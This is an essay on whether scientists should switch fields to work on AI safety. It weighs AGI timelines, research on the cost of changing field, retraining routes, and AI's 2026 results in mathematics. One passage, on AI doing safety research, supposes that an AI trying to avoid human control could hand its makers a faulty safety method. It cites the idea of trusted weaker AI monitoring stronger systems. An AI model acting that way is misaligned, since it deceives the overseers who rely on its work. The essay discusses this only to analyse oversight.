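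Safety work can also backfire, and 80,000 Hours admits that it is extremely hard to know whether one's work on AI makes things better or worse. For example, testing a model for dangerous abilities might show a company how to improve those abilities, or a badly written law might give control of AI to a single government. If a project had a 60% chance of doing good and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, its expected value would be one-fifth of what it would be if the good were certain.

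### Which skills are scarce

Todd said that when 80,000 Hours surveyed organisations it considers useful, many reported that their greatest shortage was in operations, the work of running an organisation, such as management, hiring and accounting. They were also short of people in communications, and there was still a great need in policy and government. Technical AI researchers remain useful, but a scientist who has run a large laboratory may contribute more by managing people than by learning to write code.

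80,000 Hours recruits people into these jobs and chose the organisations it surveyed, so its survey isn't a neutral picture of demand. Employers may also say they need a skill that they can't afford to hire for. More concretely, Todd said that METR had about 30 potentially valuable projects but enough staff for only one or two each quarter. At that rate, the projects would take between four and seven and a half years to finish, and Kokotajlo expects AGI sooner than that. One more capable person at METR could therefore do work that otherwise wouldn't get done.

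Such organisations can still have many good applicants for a post. 80,000 Hours says there are hundreds of relevant jobs, and its newsletter has more than 500,000 subscribers. A researcher who beats an almost equally good candidate adds little directly, though the other candidate may then do useful safety work elsewhere. Someone with a rare combination of skills, such as experience of both weapons inspection and computer hardware, is much harder to replace.

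Amodei's proposals would also create work. He wants every frontier AI company to give outside evaluators the same continuous access that employees have, as Anthropic has begun to do, and he wants laws that require risk assessments and audits. Someone would have to do the audits and check that companies keep to any agreed limit on speed.

It is uncertain whether governments will support this. The writer Alberto noted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all backed Amodei's September essay, while President Trump rejected a slowdown and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Such opposition could make governance work hopeless, or unusually valuable if a few well-informed officials could change a government's position. The value of governance work is harder to estimate than that of technical work because so much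 may depend on a handful of decisions.

### Whether to work on safety now or later

Some safety work is more valuable early and some is more valuable late, for reasons Toby Ord explained in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He compared looking into the future to being nearsighted, because people can't see the details of a distant danger and may spend years on the wrong problem. Direct research is therefore usually more useful shortly before it is needed. Ord thought that research done too early could be worth less than a tenth as much.

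Other work grows in value over time. An hour spent persuading capable people to join a field might lead to a hundred extra hours of research later. Learning skills and choosing a better direction bring benefits for longer if done early. Some research also has to begin early because each stage depends on the one before, though Ord was unsure how many years this takes.

In 2014 Ord cited surveys that put human-level AI in about 2040 or 2050, so he recommended spending the next decade mainly building up the field and leaving most direct research until later. That decade has passed, and many people now expect AGI much sooner. Those with short timelines can use his reasoning to justify direct work today, while someone who expects AGI in 2060 still has a reason to train, recruit others or build institutions first.

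Cotton-Barratt added that a problem which arrives early will have had less work done on it. He compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that. He estimated their relative value by multiplying three ratios, using the median guesses of researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

- how likely AI was to come soon rather than later (0.22);
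- how well targeted present work was for the early case compared with the later one (1.5);
- how much more work the later problem would eventually receive (10).

The product is 3.3, so extra work on the early case was worth about three times as much, even though that case was much less likely. But the lowest guesses multiply to 0.12 and the highest to 153.

In a second model, work done now attracts more work later, so early effort on the distant problem has decades to multiply. With Cotton-Barratt's figures, this made work on the later case about 50% more valuable than work on the earlier one, the reverse of the first model's result. He thought each model exaggerated in its own direction and that the truth probably lay between them. He was most confident that neither kind of work was likely to be hundreds of times better than the other, so a very good opportunity in one would usually beat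 an ordinary opportunity in the other.

The first model can be rerun with newer figures. Ord now gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so an early arrival is a quarter as likely as a later one. Suppose safety work grows by 10% to 25% a year, the past growth rate of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and supplies many safety researchers. The total work done over the next 20 years would then be 9 to 42 times that done over the next five. Multiplying this ratio by a quarter makes work on the early case about two to ten times as valuable as work on the later one.

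Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which gives that growth rate, warns against relying on it alone. This rough research note compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the surviving world is better. Forethought estimates that this world would be 30% to 50% more valuable with automation in 2035 than in 2027, because institutions would have longer to prepare and a small group would be less likely to seize power.

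Preparing for 2027 would therefore do as much good as preparing for 2035 only if it let a person reduce the risk of takeover by 30% to 50% more. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could probably do this. Donors probably couldn't, because new organisations and staff need time before they can use large amounts of money well.

A botanist who needs three years of training can do almost nothing about AGI if it arrives in 2027. Her work will matter mainly if AGI arrives in the 2030s, so she should plan for that, even if she thinks 2027 is quite likely. This weakens the case for rushing to leave her current project.

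### If AI can do safety research

If AI automates research in general, it will probably automate much of safety research too. Companies could then use one generation of AI to make the next one safe, which 80,000 Hours lists among the approaches that might work. Forethought points out that once an AI can do a job, people can run as many copies as they can afford, without finding and training each one. A safety result that takes a person two years might take thousands of copies an afternoon.

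Donors may therefore do better to save some of their money to spend on AI labor later. A newcomer's safety research could also lose value, just as their biology research could. This is a strong reason to avoid long technical projects that any capable AI could do, unless people will need the results before such an AI exists or before they can trust it.

Trust is the main difficulty, since an AI acting to avoid human control might give its makers a faulty safety method. Forethought suggests that weaker AI systems people already trust could watch and restrain stronger ones, though this works less well if abilities improve very quickly. Human researchers can therefore do useful work beforehand on ways to supervise AI researchers and check their results. The same AI might also speed up work on making systems more powerful. If it doubles the speed of both this work and safety research, safety research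 will be no further along than it would have been otherwise when dangerous systems arrive, and legislators will have half as long to respond.

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, suggests that it may also be especially valuable to speed up beneficial uses of AI first, because automated research will change the world in which later, more powerful systems emerge. For example, if AI improves computer security before it becomes good at attacking computers, later systems will have fewer weaknesses to exploit. A security researcher could help with this without studying AI alignment.

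Safety careers may also continue after the first AGI arrives. 80,000 Hours expects unusually good opportunities for one to ten years afterward, when each person could direct hundreds of AI workers. Someone who understands the risks and has influence by then might do more in one of those years than in several years now. But that requires companies to leave real decisions to people, and commercial competition gives them a reason not to.

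### Working inside an AI company

Many of the best-paid safety jobs are at the companies building AGI, and 80,000 Hours describes deep disagreement about whether to take them. Some people think nobody should work for these companies. Others want staff who are concerned about safety at even the most reckless ones, and still others prefer to strengthen the company they consider most responsible.

Amodei supports the last option by arguing that a leading company can make its rivals safer, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Rivals can copy the safety methods it publishes, and they also compete with it for staff. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. This suggests that a talented researcher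 could influence several companies with a single job decision, but Amodei gives no examples or figures, and he has a stake in the claim because he runs Anthropic.

Amodei accepts that the strategy has a drawback, because being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, so he doesn't think the safety gains justify the faster race. Amodei also says that the strategy works to some extent from second place, which Mowshowitz takes as a reason for Anthropic not to lead.

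Their disagreement depends partly on how much safety a company can achieve through care and good engineering. If known methods are nearly good enough, a careful company at the front could prevent a disaster. If nobody yet knows how to control AI that is much more capable than people, a careful leader could still lose control of it, and do so sooner. An individual's effect also depends on the particular job. Someone who can delay the release of a dangerous model affects safety much more than someone who makes a popular product slightly more reliable, even if both have "safety" in their job titles.

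### 80,000 Hours and its critics

80,000 Hours decided in 2025 to concentrate on helping AGI go well. It argues that AGI before 2030 is likely enough to act on, that the risks include human extinction, and that very few people are working on them. It concludes that anyone who can help probably should, because nothing else they could do is likely to have as much effect.

Some critics see effective altruism's focus on AI as a gamble on technology companies' promises. If AGI proves much harder than the companies expect, the movement will have taken people and money from climate change, food security and other problems already hurting people, mostly outside the rich countries where the movement is strongest. Defenders reply that AI will have large effects even if progress soon slows. They also distinguish between the importance of a problem and the value of adding one more person to it. Climate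 change could be the world's most important problem and still gain less from an extra researcher, because so many people already work on it.

That reply is right in principle, but it doesn't prove that AI is the better choice for everyone. Malaria also has far fewer people working on it than its death toll would justify, and those people can count the lives they save. AI safety's advantage in the sum above came from multiplying a tiny reduction in risk by the entire population. Someone who distrusts such calculations can reasonably prefer a smaller benefit they can measure.

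A philosophical objection applies to the larger claim that preventing extinction is astronomically valuable because of all the people who could live in the future. If humanity has a one in six chance of going extinct every century, it would survive for another five centuries on average. Removing this century's risk completely but leaving later risks unchanged would raise the average to six, a gain of only one century. The future is astronomically long only if the risk falls to a very low level and stays there. Some advocates of safety work think that well-controlled AI would bring this about, which would answer the objection, but they have to defend that belief too. The estimate of 38,000 lives doesn't depend on that belief, because it counts only people alive now.

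80,000 Hours doesn't advise everyone to switch, accepting that some people are better placed or more motivated to do something else. It estimates that a person can probably achieve at least ten times more in work that really suits them. If AI safety work were ten times as valuable as work in another field, a tenfold better fit with that field would cancel the advantage.

Some researchers can help without giving up that fit. 80,000 Hours lists engineered pandemics among the dangers that faster technological progress could increase, and Todd says reducing them mainly takes engineering and company-building. A virologist who moves from basic research to detecting new diseases would work on one of the risks of AGI while still using most of what she knows.

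## What it costs to change research field

Most researchers who leave their field for AI would give up much more than the virologist, including specialised knowledge, a reputation and sometimes a secure job. The fifth premise is that these losses are smaller than the gain from moving. There is little evidence about people who left their field because of AGI, but several studies have followed scientists who changed fields for other reasons.

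### The pivot penalty

In *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), one of the largest of these studies, Ryan Hill and his colleagues found that the further researchers move from their previous work, the less impact their new papers have.

They measured distance by looking at which journals a paper cites. If a new paper cites the same journals as its author's earlier papers, in the same proportions, its distance is 0. If it cites none of them, its distance is 1. In between, the distance is

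1 − (a · b)/(|a| |b|),

where a lists how often the earlier papers cite each journal, and b does the same for the new paper. Suppose a physicist's earlier papers cite one physics journal 400 times and another 300 times. Her new paper cites the first of these 30 times and a machine-learning journal 40 times. Multiplying the matching entries gives 400 × 30 = 12,000. The lengths of the two lists, by Pythagoras' theorem, are 500 and 50. Her distance is therefore 1 − 12,000/25,000, or 0.52.

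The main sample was 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015. A paper counted as high-impact if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work, 7.4% were high-impact, compared with 2.2% of those furthest away. Since each paper was compared only with others from its own field and year, moving to a heavily cited field such as AI would not by itself make a paper more likely to count as high-impact. Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* reports a similar trend in 1.7 million US patents.

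Some of this gap might exist because less successful researchers move further. Hill and colleagues therefore also compared papers by the same person, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Physics World reports that a person's closest work was 2.1% more likely to be high-impact and their most distant work 1.8% less likely. If these are percentage points, as seems likely, the gap falls from 5.2 points to 3.9, so about three-quarters remains.

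Preprints that moved far from the author's earlier work were also 35% less likely to be published in a journal. The citation figures may therefore understate the penalty for changing field, because they leave out papers that no journal accepted. The penalty was slightly larger for older researchers, which is a mild reason for those who plan to move to do so early.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) notes that Hill's team found support for the explanation that the penalty arises because expertise, reputation and professional contacts stay largely in the old field. How much of the penalty applies to AI work may depend on the job. A company can test an engineer's code without knowing her reputation, so she might avoid some of the penalty. Someone who moves into governance will probably need new contacts even more than an academic does.

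### How far to trust it

The study is observational, so it can't show that moving caused the fall in impact. People may change subject because their old work has stopped going well, and comparing papers by the same person doesn't rule this out. The study could also understate the fall for someone who moves only because AGI seems near. People who moved voluntarily presumably thought they had a good idea for the new field, and this person may not have one.

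The study also measures the penalty for individual papers rather than for whole careers. A physicist's first paper on machine learning is far from her previous work, but her tenth may be close to the nine before it, so much of the penalty may fall in the first few years. She has plenty of time to recover if AGI is 30 years away, but if it is four years away, the penalty could affect most of the work she does before then.

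AI research has changed greatly since the main sample ended in 2015. A newcomer can now use free software and ask an AI model to explain a paper, which may make switching fields easier. But much of the most important work now happens inside a few companies and needs more chips than an outsider can get.

Citations are also a poor measure of what many people want to achieve by moving to AI. A safety method that prevents an accident at one company may do enormous good but receive few citations. A highly cited paper may have brought a discovery forward by only a month, because several other groups were about to publish the same thing. A researcher who moves to a neglected problem could therefore accomplish more even if their work is cited less.

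The Unjournal, an organisation that publishes reviews of research, obtained one evaluation of an earlier version of the study. Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that the evaluator praised its data and broad scope but thought it had not sufficiently explored the benefits of pivoting. The evaluator also suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain some of the results, and questioned measuring distance by journals instead of fields. This last concern is relevant to AI because a mathematician who applies a familiar theorem to neural networks may cite entirely new journals while doing much the same kind of work.

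### When the new subject is in demand

The COVID-19 pandemic gave many scientists a reason to change direction that was unrelated to how their previous work was going. Hill and colleagues compared 83,000 COVID-19 papers with 2.63 million other papers published in 2020. The COVID papers had more impact than average, but their impact was lower the further they were from their authors' previous work.

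If the same pattern holds in AI, a newcomer will benefit from interest in the subject but lose more the further she moves from familiar work. A statistical physicist who studies how neural networks learn might do better than she would have in physics, but she might do worse if she tried to become an expert on AI law. Dashun Wang, who co-led the study, told Physics World that researchers shouldn't avoid change but should anchor new work in the conventions of either their old field or the one they are entering.

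The comparison with the pandemic has limits. In early 2020 nobody had years of experience with COVID-19, although some people knew a lot about similar viruses. Someone who enters AI today has to compete with thousands of people who have worked on it for a decade. COVID papers may also have been cited so often partly because so many other people were writing about the same disease. AI papers could be cited more for the same reason, without each paper being more useful.

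### Studies that favour change

Other research seems to show that changing topic is good for scientists. Yang (2025) studied 1.4 million scientists and 27.6 million papers from 1950 to 2020, and measured success by disruption, which is high when later papers cite a paper without also citing the older work it built on. According to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of research on the subject, papers were 39% more likely to be disruptive for each standard-deviation increase in topic switching.

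*The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) found something similar over whole careers. It followed 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years and measured how readily each explored new fields. Everyone became less likely to write highly disruptive papers as they got older, but the decline varied widely. Scientists who explored more kept innovating for longer, but published substantially fewer papers a year throughout their careers. The sample leaves out people who changed field and then gave up research, so it probably makes exploration look safer than it is.

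These results are compatible with the pivot penalty because a paper can be disruptive, changing how a few specialists think, without becoming one of the most cited in its field. The studies also measure different kinds of movement. *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023) distinguishes how often scientists change topic from how far they move. A chemist could switch between neighbouring problems every two years without ever moving as far as from chemistry to AI governance. Yang's result is therefore a better argument for variety than for one very large move.

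Career stage matters too. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that the most productive scientists switched topics less than average in the first 12 years of their careers and more than average after that. The paper suggests that some young scientists switch because their first subject was too difficult or didn't interest them, in which case low productivity would lead to switching rather than result from it. In biomedicine, *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* found that a one-standard-deviation increase in specialisation raised the impact of a researcher's papers by about 26%. The benefit was smaller for experienced researchers but never became a disadvantage.

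A researcher also has to consider the future of the old field. Some machine-learning researchers kept to their earlier directions while deep learning, the approach behind AlexNet, was taking over. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) found that persistent researchers tended to publish more, but that after 2013 their work tended to have less impact, a disadvantage that grew gradually over the following decade. If AI is about to transform another field in the same way, scientists who stay put may not keep the success they have now. But the machine-learning researchers who adapted could do so without leaving machine learning, a much smaller move than most people from other fields would have to make.

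Many Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States after 1991. George Borjas and Kirk Doran found in *Cognitive Mobility* (2015) that American mathematicians moved away from the areas that received many of the newcomers. The competition seems to have mattered more to them than the chance to learn from the newcomers. AI that is good at some kinds of mathematics might have a similar effect, though it could spread to people's new topics much faster than human rivals did.

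### Starting again as a doctoral student

The penalty for changing field might disappear at the beginning of a career, when people have less expertise to lose. Xiang and colleagues tested this with all 171,347 PhD applications to a large American research university between 2013 and 2023. About 38.5% of applicants wanted to study a different subject from that of their last degree. The researchers measured the distance between the two subjects by comparing the text of abstracts published in each.

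Applicants who changed subject had slightly worse grades, but this didn't fully explain why fewer got in. After adjusting for grades, test scores, the applicant's previous university and other differences, an average-sized change of subject reduced the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 15%. A fall of 0.06 in grade point average, on a four-point scale, had about the same effect. This effect is too small to be a good reason for a student who is otherwise ready to apply to an AI programme to hold back.

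A recommendation from someone in the new field may reduce the penalty. The study's main estimate was a reduction of about three-quarters, which was not statistically significant, but the effect was significant when the researchers measured changes of subject in two other ways. Working with an AI researcher before applying therefore seems sensible, and would also let the student find out whether they like the work.

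Changing subject had a larger effect after admission. At any given time, a student who had made an average-sized change was 10.7% less likely to graduate than one who had not changed. If the chance of graduating were constant over time, this would lengthen an average five-year degree to about five years and seven months. Few students finish in the first years, so the actual delay is probably shorter. Some of the difference may also come from students who never finish.

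The students who moved published as many papers and received as many citations as the others. There was no reliable sign that more of them had outstanding success. A new PhD student therefore seems to avoid much of the penalty that established researchers face, but can't expect an advantage from being an outsider. The data cover all subjects at one university, and AI programmes may be more welcoming to physicists, or harder to enter, than the average programme.

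Students halfway through a doctorate have some evidence on how long to stay with a first topic. Sotaro Shibayama's group surveyed 270 life scientists about their training and followed their publications for 15 years after the PhD. The University of Tokyo's *A research paper from Prof. Sotaro Shibayama's group* reports that more time on the first topic went with more original research later, up to a point, after which it went with less. Work on an unfashionable dissertation can therefore teach a student something that remains useful after a change of subject. But a student who already knows how to design and complete a project may gain little besides the degree from two more years of similar work.

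### How long retraining takes

The quickest formal route into a new field for an established scientist is a fellowship. The Simons Foundation, which funds research in mathematics and science, started one in 2022 for people moving between quantitative fields. Physics Today's *The promises and perils of a mid-career pivot* (2024) describes the terms. Fellows spend a year with a mentor in the new field. The foundation pays their salary and $10,000 for travel and other expenses, and gives the mentor $50,000 for research. Fellows can then apply for up to $1.5 million over five years to continue. There were only seven fellows in 2024, so most researchers would have to find another way to pay for such a year.

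One of the seven was Nabil Iqbal, a string theorist at Durham University in the UK. He had wanted to learn machine learning, but his teaching left him little time. The fellowship let him spend a year in Amsterdam working on a deep-learning problem involving geometry. Early that year he wasn't sure what he would do afterwards, because he still loved his old field.

Learning engineering can also take about a year, as the Amsterdam master's student estimated, but that student was already in AI. A physicist who writes simulations every day may need no more than that, while someone who has never programmed could easily need two years or more. A PhD usually takes four or five years. The table gives the chance that AGI arrives before the training ends, assuming a constant yearly rate.

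| Route | Training time | Median 4 years | Median 12 years | Median 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship, or engineering for someone with the background | 1 year | 16% | 6% | 1.4% |
| Engineering for someone who has to learn programming first | 2 years | 29% | 11% | 3% |
| PhD | 5 years | 58% | 25% | 7% |

These figures slightly overstate how long it takes to start contributing through a PhD, because doctoral students often publish useful research long before they graduate. If one year of a fellowship leaves a researcher competent but not yet able to contribute anything new, the figure for the fellowship is too low.

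### Which skills carry over

Physicists already use much of the mathematics behind machine learning, and many have run large simulations and analysed noisy data. The astrophysicist Viviana Acquaviva moved into machine learning about a decade before she took a Simons fellowship in climate science. She told Physics Today that she was a physicist who knew some AI and wanted to learn about the Earth. Her second move was easier because her data and simulation skills were useful in all three subjects.

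Mathematicians bring linear algebra, probability and the habit of noticing gaps in an argument, all of which are useful for the theory of how models learn and for attempts to prove that a system will behave safely. Mathematicians may have to get used to a different standard of success, since a method in machine learning can work well for years before anyone can explain it. Iqbal enjoyed being able to test an idea and improve it straight away, which is rare in string theory.

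Neuroscientists know how to investigate a system that nobody designed in detail, and Sohl-Dickstein wanted them to apply that skill to AI models. In some ways models are easier to study than brains, because a researcher can record every unit and repeat an experiment exactly. Skill in operating on animals or running a brain scanner won't transfer, so a theoretical neuroscientist will probably find the move easier than an experimental one.

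Biologists often know less of the mathematics, but they are used to designing controls and working with systems in which many things change at once, which should help them test how AI models behave. Their knowledge of disease is also useful for judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a microbiologist can do that work without first becoming a machine-learning engineer.

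Learning how people in a field think can take longer than learning its techniques. Geoffrey West, a theoretical physicist who moved into biology in his fifties, was surprised by how qualitative biology could be, and spent what he called a huge amount of time turning complicated mathematics into something simple. He worked with the biologist James Brown. A newcomer to AI may similarly need a collaborator who knows which problems are still open and which ones people abandoned years ago for good reasons.

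Outsiders can also contribute something that established researchers lack. Xiang and colleagues mention the physicists who helped to start molecular biology and the psychologists who changed how economists think about decisions. These examples are famous because they worked, so they are weak evidence about the average newcomer. But they show that a field can benefit from newcomers even if most of them are less successful than they would have been in their old field. That benefit should matter more to researchers who want to help with AI for unselfish reasons than to those who mainly want a successful career.

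### Posts, grants and students

Established scientists who change fields give up some things that citation studies can't measure. When Larry Abbott moved from particle physics to neuroscience in the 1980s, he was "terrified". He told Physics Today that he didn't know the field, nobody in it knew him, and he had no grants or students. He succeeded partly because Eve Marder, a neuroscientist at his university, taught him and published with him. The US Department of Energy, which had been funding his physics, also "looked the other way" until he won a neuroscience grant.

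Few researchers can count on that much tolerance, and funding for a new subject may not be enough to persuade them to move. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied how biomedical scientists responded to US government grants for particular topics, and found that it took a substantial amount of funding to get a scientist to change direction even slightly. This suggests that scientists expect to lose a lot by moving, though some may simply prefer the subject they chose.

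AI companies pay far more than researchers typically earn from grants, so lost salary is rarely the main problem for someone they want to hire. Lost income matters more for people who go into government, take an unpaid year to retrain or become students again. A person with children, or with a visa that depends on a job, may be unable to take even a risk that seems small.

Moving can also damage a person's standing in both fields. Mark Bowick, a physicist in Santa Barbara who has changed subject, said that people in the new field may think a newcomer is a dilettante, while old colleagues may think he is "washed up". Alexie Leauthaud, an astrophysicist who also works on adapting to climate change, warned that people who switch may not fit into any department and may miss promotions. These problems are serious for an assistant professor without tenure, but matter much less to someone who plans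 to leave universities.

The losses may be temporary. A physicist interviewed for Physics Today's *The impact of switching research fields* struggled to publish after moving to computational neuroscience, but his citations rose greatly once he joined a national laboratory where he worked in teams and didn't have to teach. Nearly everyone in the two articles eventually did well, but that may be partly because journalists would have had more trouble finding people who switched fields and then left research.

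A professor who leaves the field can also set back their students. Those in the middle of a doctorate may have to change projects or find another supervisor who understands their work, and some may not finish. The professor can avoid much of this by taking no new students and staying until the current ones graduate, but that could take four years. Handing each student to a colleague is faster, but it works better in a large department than in a small one where nobody else knows the subject.

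### How hard it is to return

A researcher gives up less by moving temporarily if they can go back. Acquaviva kept her post at the New York City College of Technology during her fellowship year at Columbia University, and Iqbal could return to Durham. Alyssa Picchini Schaffer, who runs the Simons programme, considers it a good result if a fellow learns something and takes it back to their original field. A string theorist who returns after a year with a working knowledge of machine learning may be better off even if AGI is far away.

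Resigning is much harder to reverse. A tenured professor who gives up her post would have to compete for another, perhaps against younger people who published in the field while she was away. If she worked for an AI company, she might have few papers from those years, since the leading companies now publish less of their research. She would probably find it easier to get another job in AI than to return to a field such as medieval history or marine biology.

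What a researcher loses by leaving also depends on the type of research. A theorist can return to an old problem with little more than a computer and a few months of reading. An experimentalist may return to find that the university has given the laboratory to someone else and that the technicians who knew how to run the equipment have left. An ecologist who stops a yearly survey can restart it but can't recover the data from the missed years.

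Working part-time in the new field avoids most of these losses. In 2024 Leauthaud was spending about three-quarters of her time on astrophysics and the rest on climate adaptation, and she planned to shift further towards climate. Mark Raizen, an experimental physicist at the University of Texas, says the safe way to change is to phase out the old work slowly while adding the new. But he also found that it is hard to keep caring about the old field once the new one becomes exciting, and that students notice. In AI, someone who spends one day a week on it will take five times as long as someone working full-time to get the same practice, and the methods may have changed by then.

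## Mathematicians facing the choice in 2026

Mathematicians can leave for a few years and return more easily than most scientists, because they have no laboratory to lose. But in 2026 AI began to solve well-known open problems, so those who leave may find less research left for them to do when they return. The argument for switching should be strongest in mathematics, because AI doesn't have to wait for experiments and software can check many of its answers. If AI isn't making research obsolete in mathematics, it probably isn't doing so in chemistry or history.

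### What AI had solved

The First Proof project gives AI unpublished research problems and asks expert mathematicians to grade the answers. According to Hindustan Times' *As AI cracks hard Math, how will my son's generation thrive?*, the best systems solved only a few of the problems in the February round, six or seven of the ten in June, and nine in October. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) gives a higher figure for February, over half, perhaps because it combines all the entries, some of which had more human help than others.

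AI has also answered questions that people had failed to answer for decades. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that in July a mathematician at Anthropic announced that the company's model Claude Fable had found a counterexample, in higher dimensions, to the Jacobian conjecture. That conjecture is about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse.

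In September OpenAI claimed to have solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can ever lead to infinite speed. About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked together for 88 hours and found such a case in a fluid pushed by an outside force. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts, produced largely by the same model, on subjects from algebra to theoretical computer science. CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026) reports that on 20 November a mathematician at Anthropic claimed that he and Claude had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is roughly 250,000 pages long, so mathematicians will need a long time to check it.

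These successes came from a much larger number of attempts. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, in 372 groups of related papers. If each group answers one problem, about 9% of the problems led to such a result. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, AI solved 2 of 68 open problems in a run with a fixed budget. A doctoral student working on one particular problem therefore can't assume that AI is about to solve it. But the average OpenAI result took only about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, so the company can try thousands of problems and retry them with each new model.

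### How far people had checked it

OpenAI published the Erdős result with comments from nine outside mathematicians, according to Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model Disproved a Famous Math Conjecture*. One of them, Will Sawin, thought about the result for a weekend and then wrote a paper improving it.

Nobody could give 722 manuscripts that much attention at once. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says about 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) expects most of the papers to be correct or fixable, but thinks some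 proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Seventeen of 722 is a small share, but experts had read few of the papers closely by then. Some may be too badly written to check. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

Lean, a computer proof checker, can confirm that a proof's steps establish a statement written in code, but a person still has to confirm that the code states the problem mathematicians had in mind. In October researchers found places where OpenAI's written solution to the Navier–Stokes problem didn't fully match the Lean version, though they didn't show that the result was wrong. Hindustan Times adds that the institute that awards the prize for the problem has yet to rule.

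Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denies this, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). If the accusation is true, the result is weaker evidence that AI can do without mathematicians.

### Whether solving problems is most of the job

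AI can clearly do some of a research mathematician's work without being AGI. The second premise is therefore at least partly true of mathematics, whether or not the first is. How much of the field it covers depends on what else mathematicians do. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto argues in *Daniel Litt*, an interview on an investment firm's website (Li and Litt, 2026), that solving problems is only part of the work and that today's models still struggle to build theories and identify the right questions.

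Jacob Tsimerman, also of Toronto, doubts that theory-building will protect people for long. He told Understanding AI that sceptics once said AI would never do mathematics, and later that it would solve contest problems but never do research. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI thinks the evidence so far is consistent both with AI soon creating new theories and with it hitting a ceiling.

Asking questions may also protect people less than they hope. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions OpenAI's October papers answered were very specific, or went against what experts believed. They suspected that the model, rather than anyone at the company, had thought of these questions. Infobae says that OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this.

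In an earlier case, people and AI shared the work of discovery. In October 2025 a group of mathematicians used AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, to search for large values of a quantity connected with the ways of shuffling a deck of cards. Its code was constructing cubes in many dimensions, a structure that specialists had overlooked for 50 years. AlphaEvolve found this structure while looking for something else, and the mathematicians recognised it when they studied the code.

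Opinions have moved quickly. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, told Quanta Magazine in the spring that AI was like a robot that could jump over a six-foot wall but couldn't plan a route up Everest. By July he was warning that AI would very soon prove a major result that no human could understand or explain.

### Jacob Tsimerman's decision

Tsimerman won a Fields Medal on 23 July 2026 and announced the same day that he was joining OpenAI to work on safety. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reported that he was leaving his university. But Globes' *כוכב המתמטיקה שחושש מבינה מלאכותית אך הצטרף ל־OpenAI* (2026), a Hebrew version of a Wall Street Journal profile, reported that he was on leave and wasn't giving up mathematics. The podcast TOE also described the move as temporary.

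He believes his old work is losing value. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he predicted that AI would be better than mathematicians at doing mathematics within two years. He has stopped taking graduate students because he fears they would be preparing for a career that may not exist. His worry makes sense if he is right about the date. Even if we treat two years as a median and assume a constant yearly chance of AI overtaking mathematicians, someone starting a five-year PhD has only an 18% chance of finishing before that happens.

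This explains why he might leave number theory, but he chose OpenAI because of AI safety. Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026) reports his view that AI could threaten humanity's existence if people fail to control it, and he had already co-written a paper on how this might happen. He considers AI safety the most important question of our time and thinks an AI laboratory is the best place for him to work on it. His decision therefore rests on the fourth premise, and he would have had a good reason to go even if mathematicians could expect another 30 years of useful work.

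Tsimerman wants to prove mathematically that systems of AI agents won't act in unintended ways. He would also like tests in which a model can't perform certain operations until other conditions hold, though he admits this is much easier to say than to do. One difficulty is that a proof guarantees only what its statement specifies. Mathematicians can disagree about whether a few lines of code describe a moving fluid correctly, and writing down everything an AI system must never do is far harder.

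If AI will be better than he is at mathematics within two years, it will soon be better at proving theorems about AI too, which creates a tension in his plan. His proofs might matter most before then, or in deciding what AI should prove. He may also do a lot of good by recruiting people. He told Understanding AI that he was using the publicity from his medal to direct people into AI safety, which most newcomers to the field couldn't do.

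### What the move cost him

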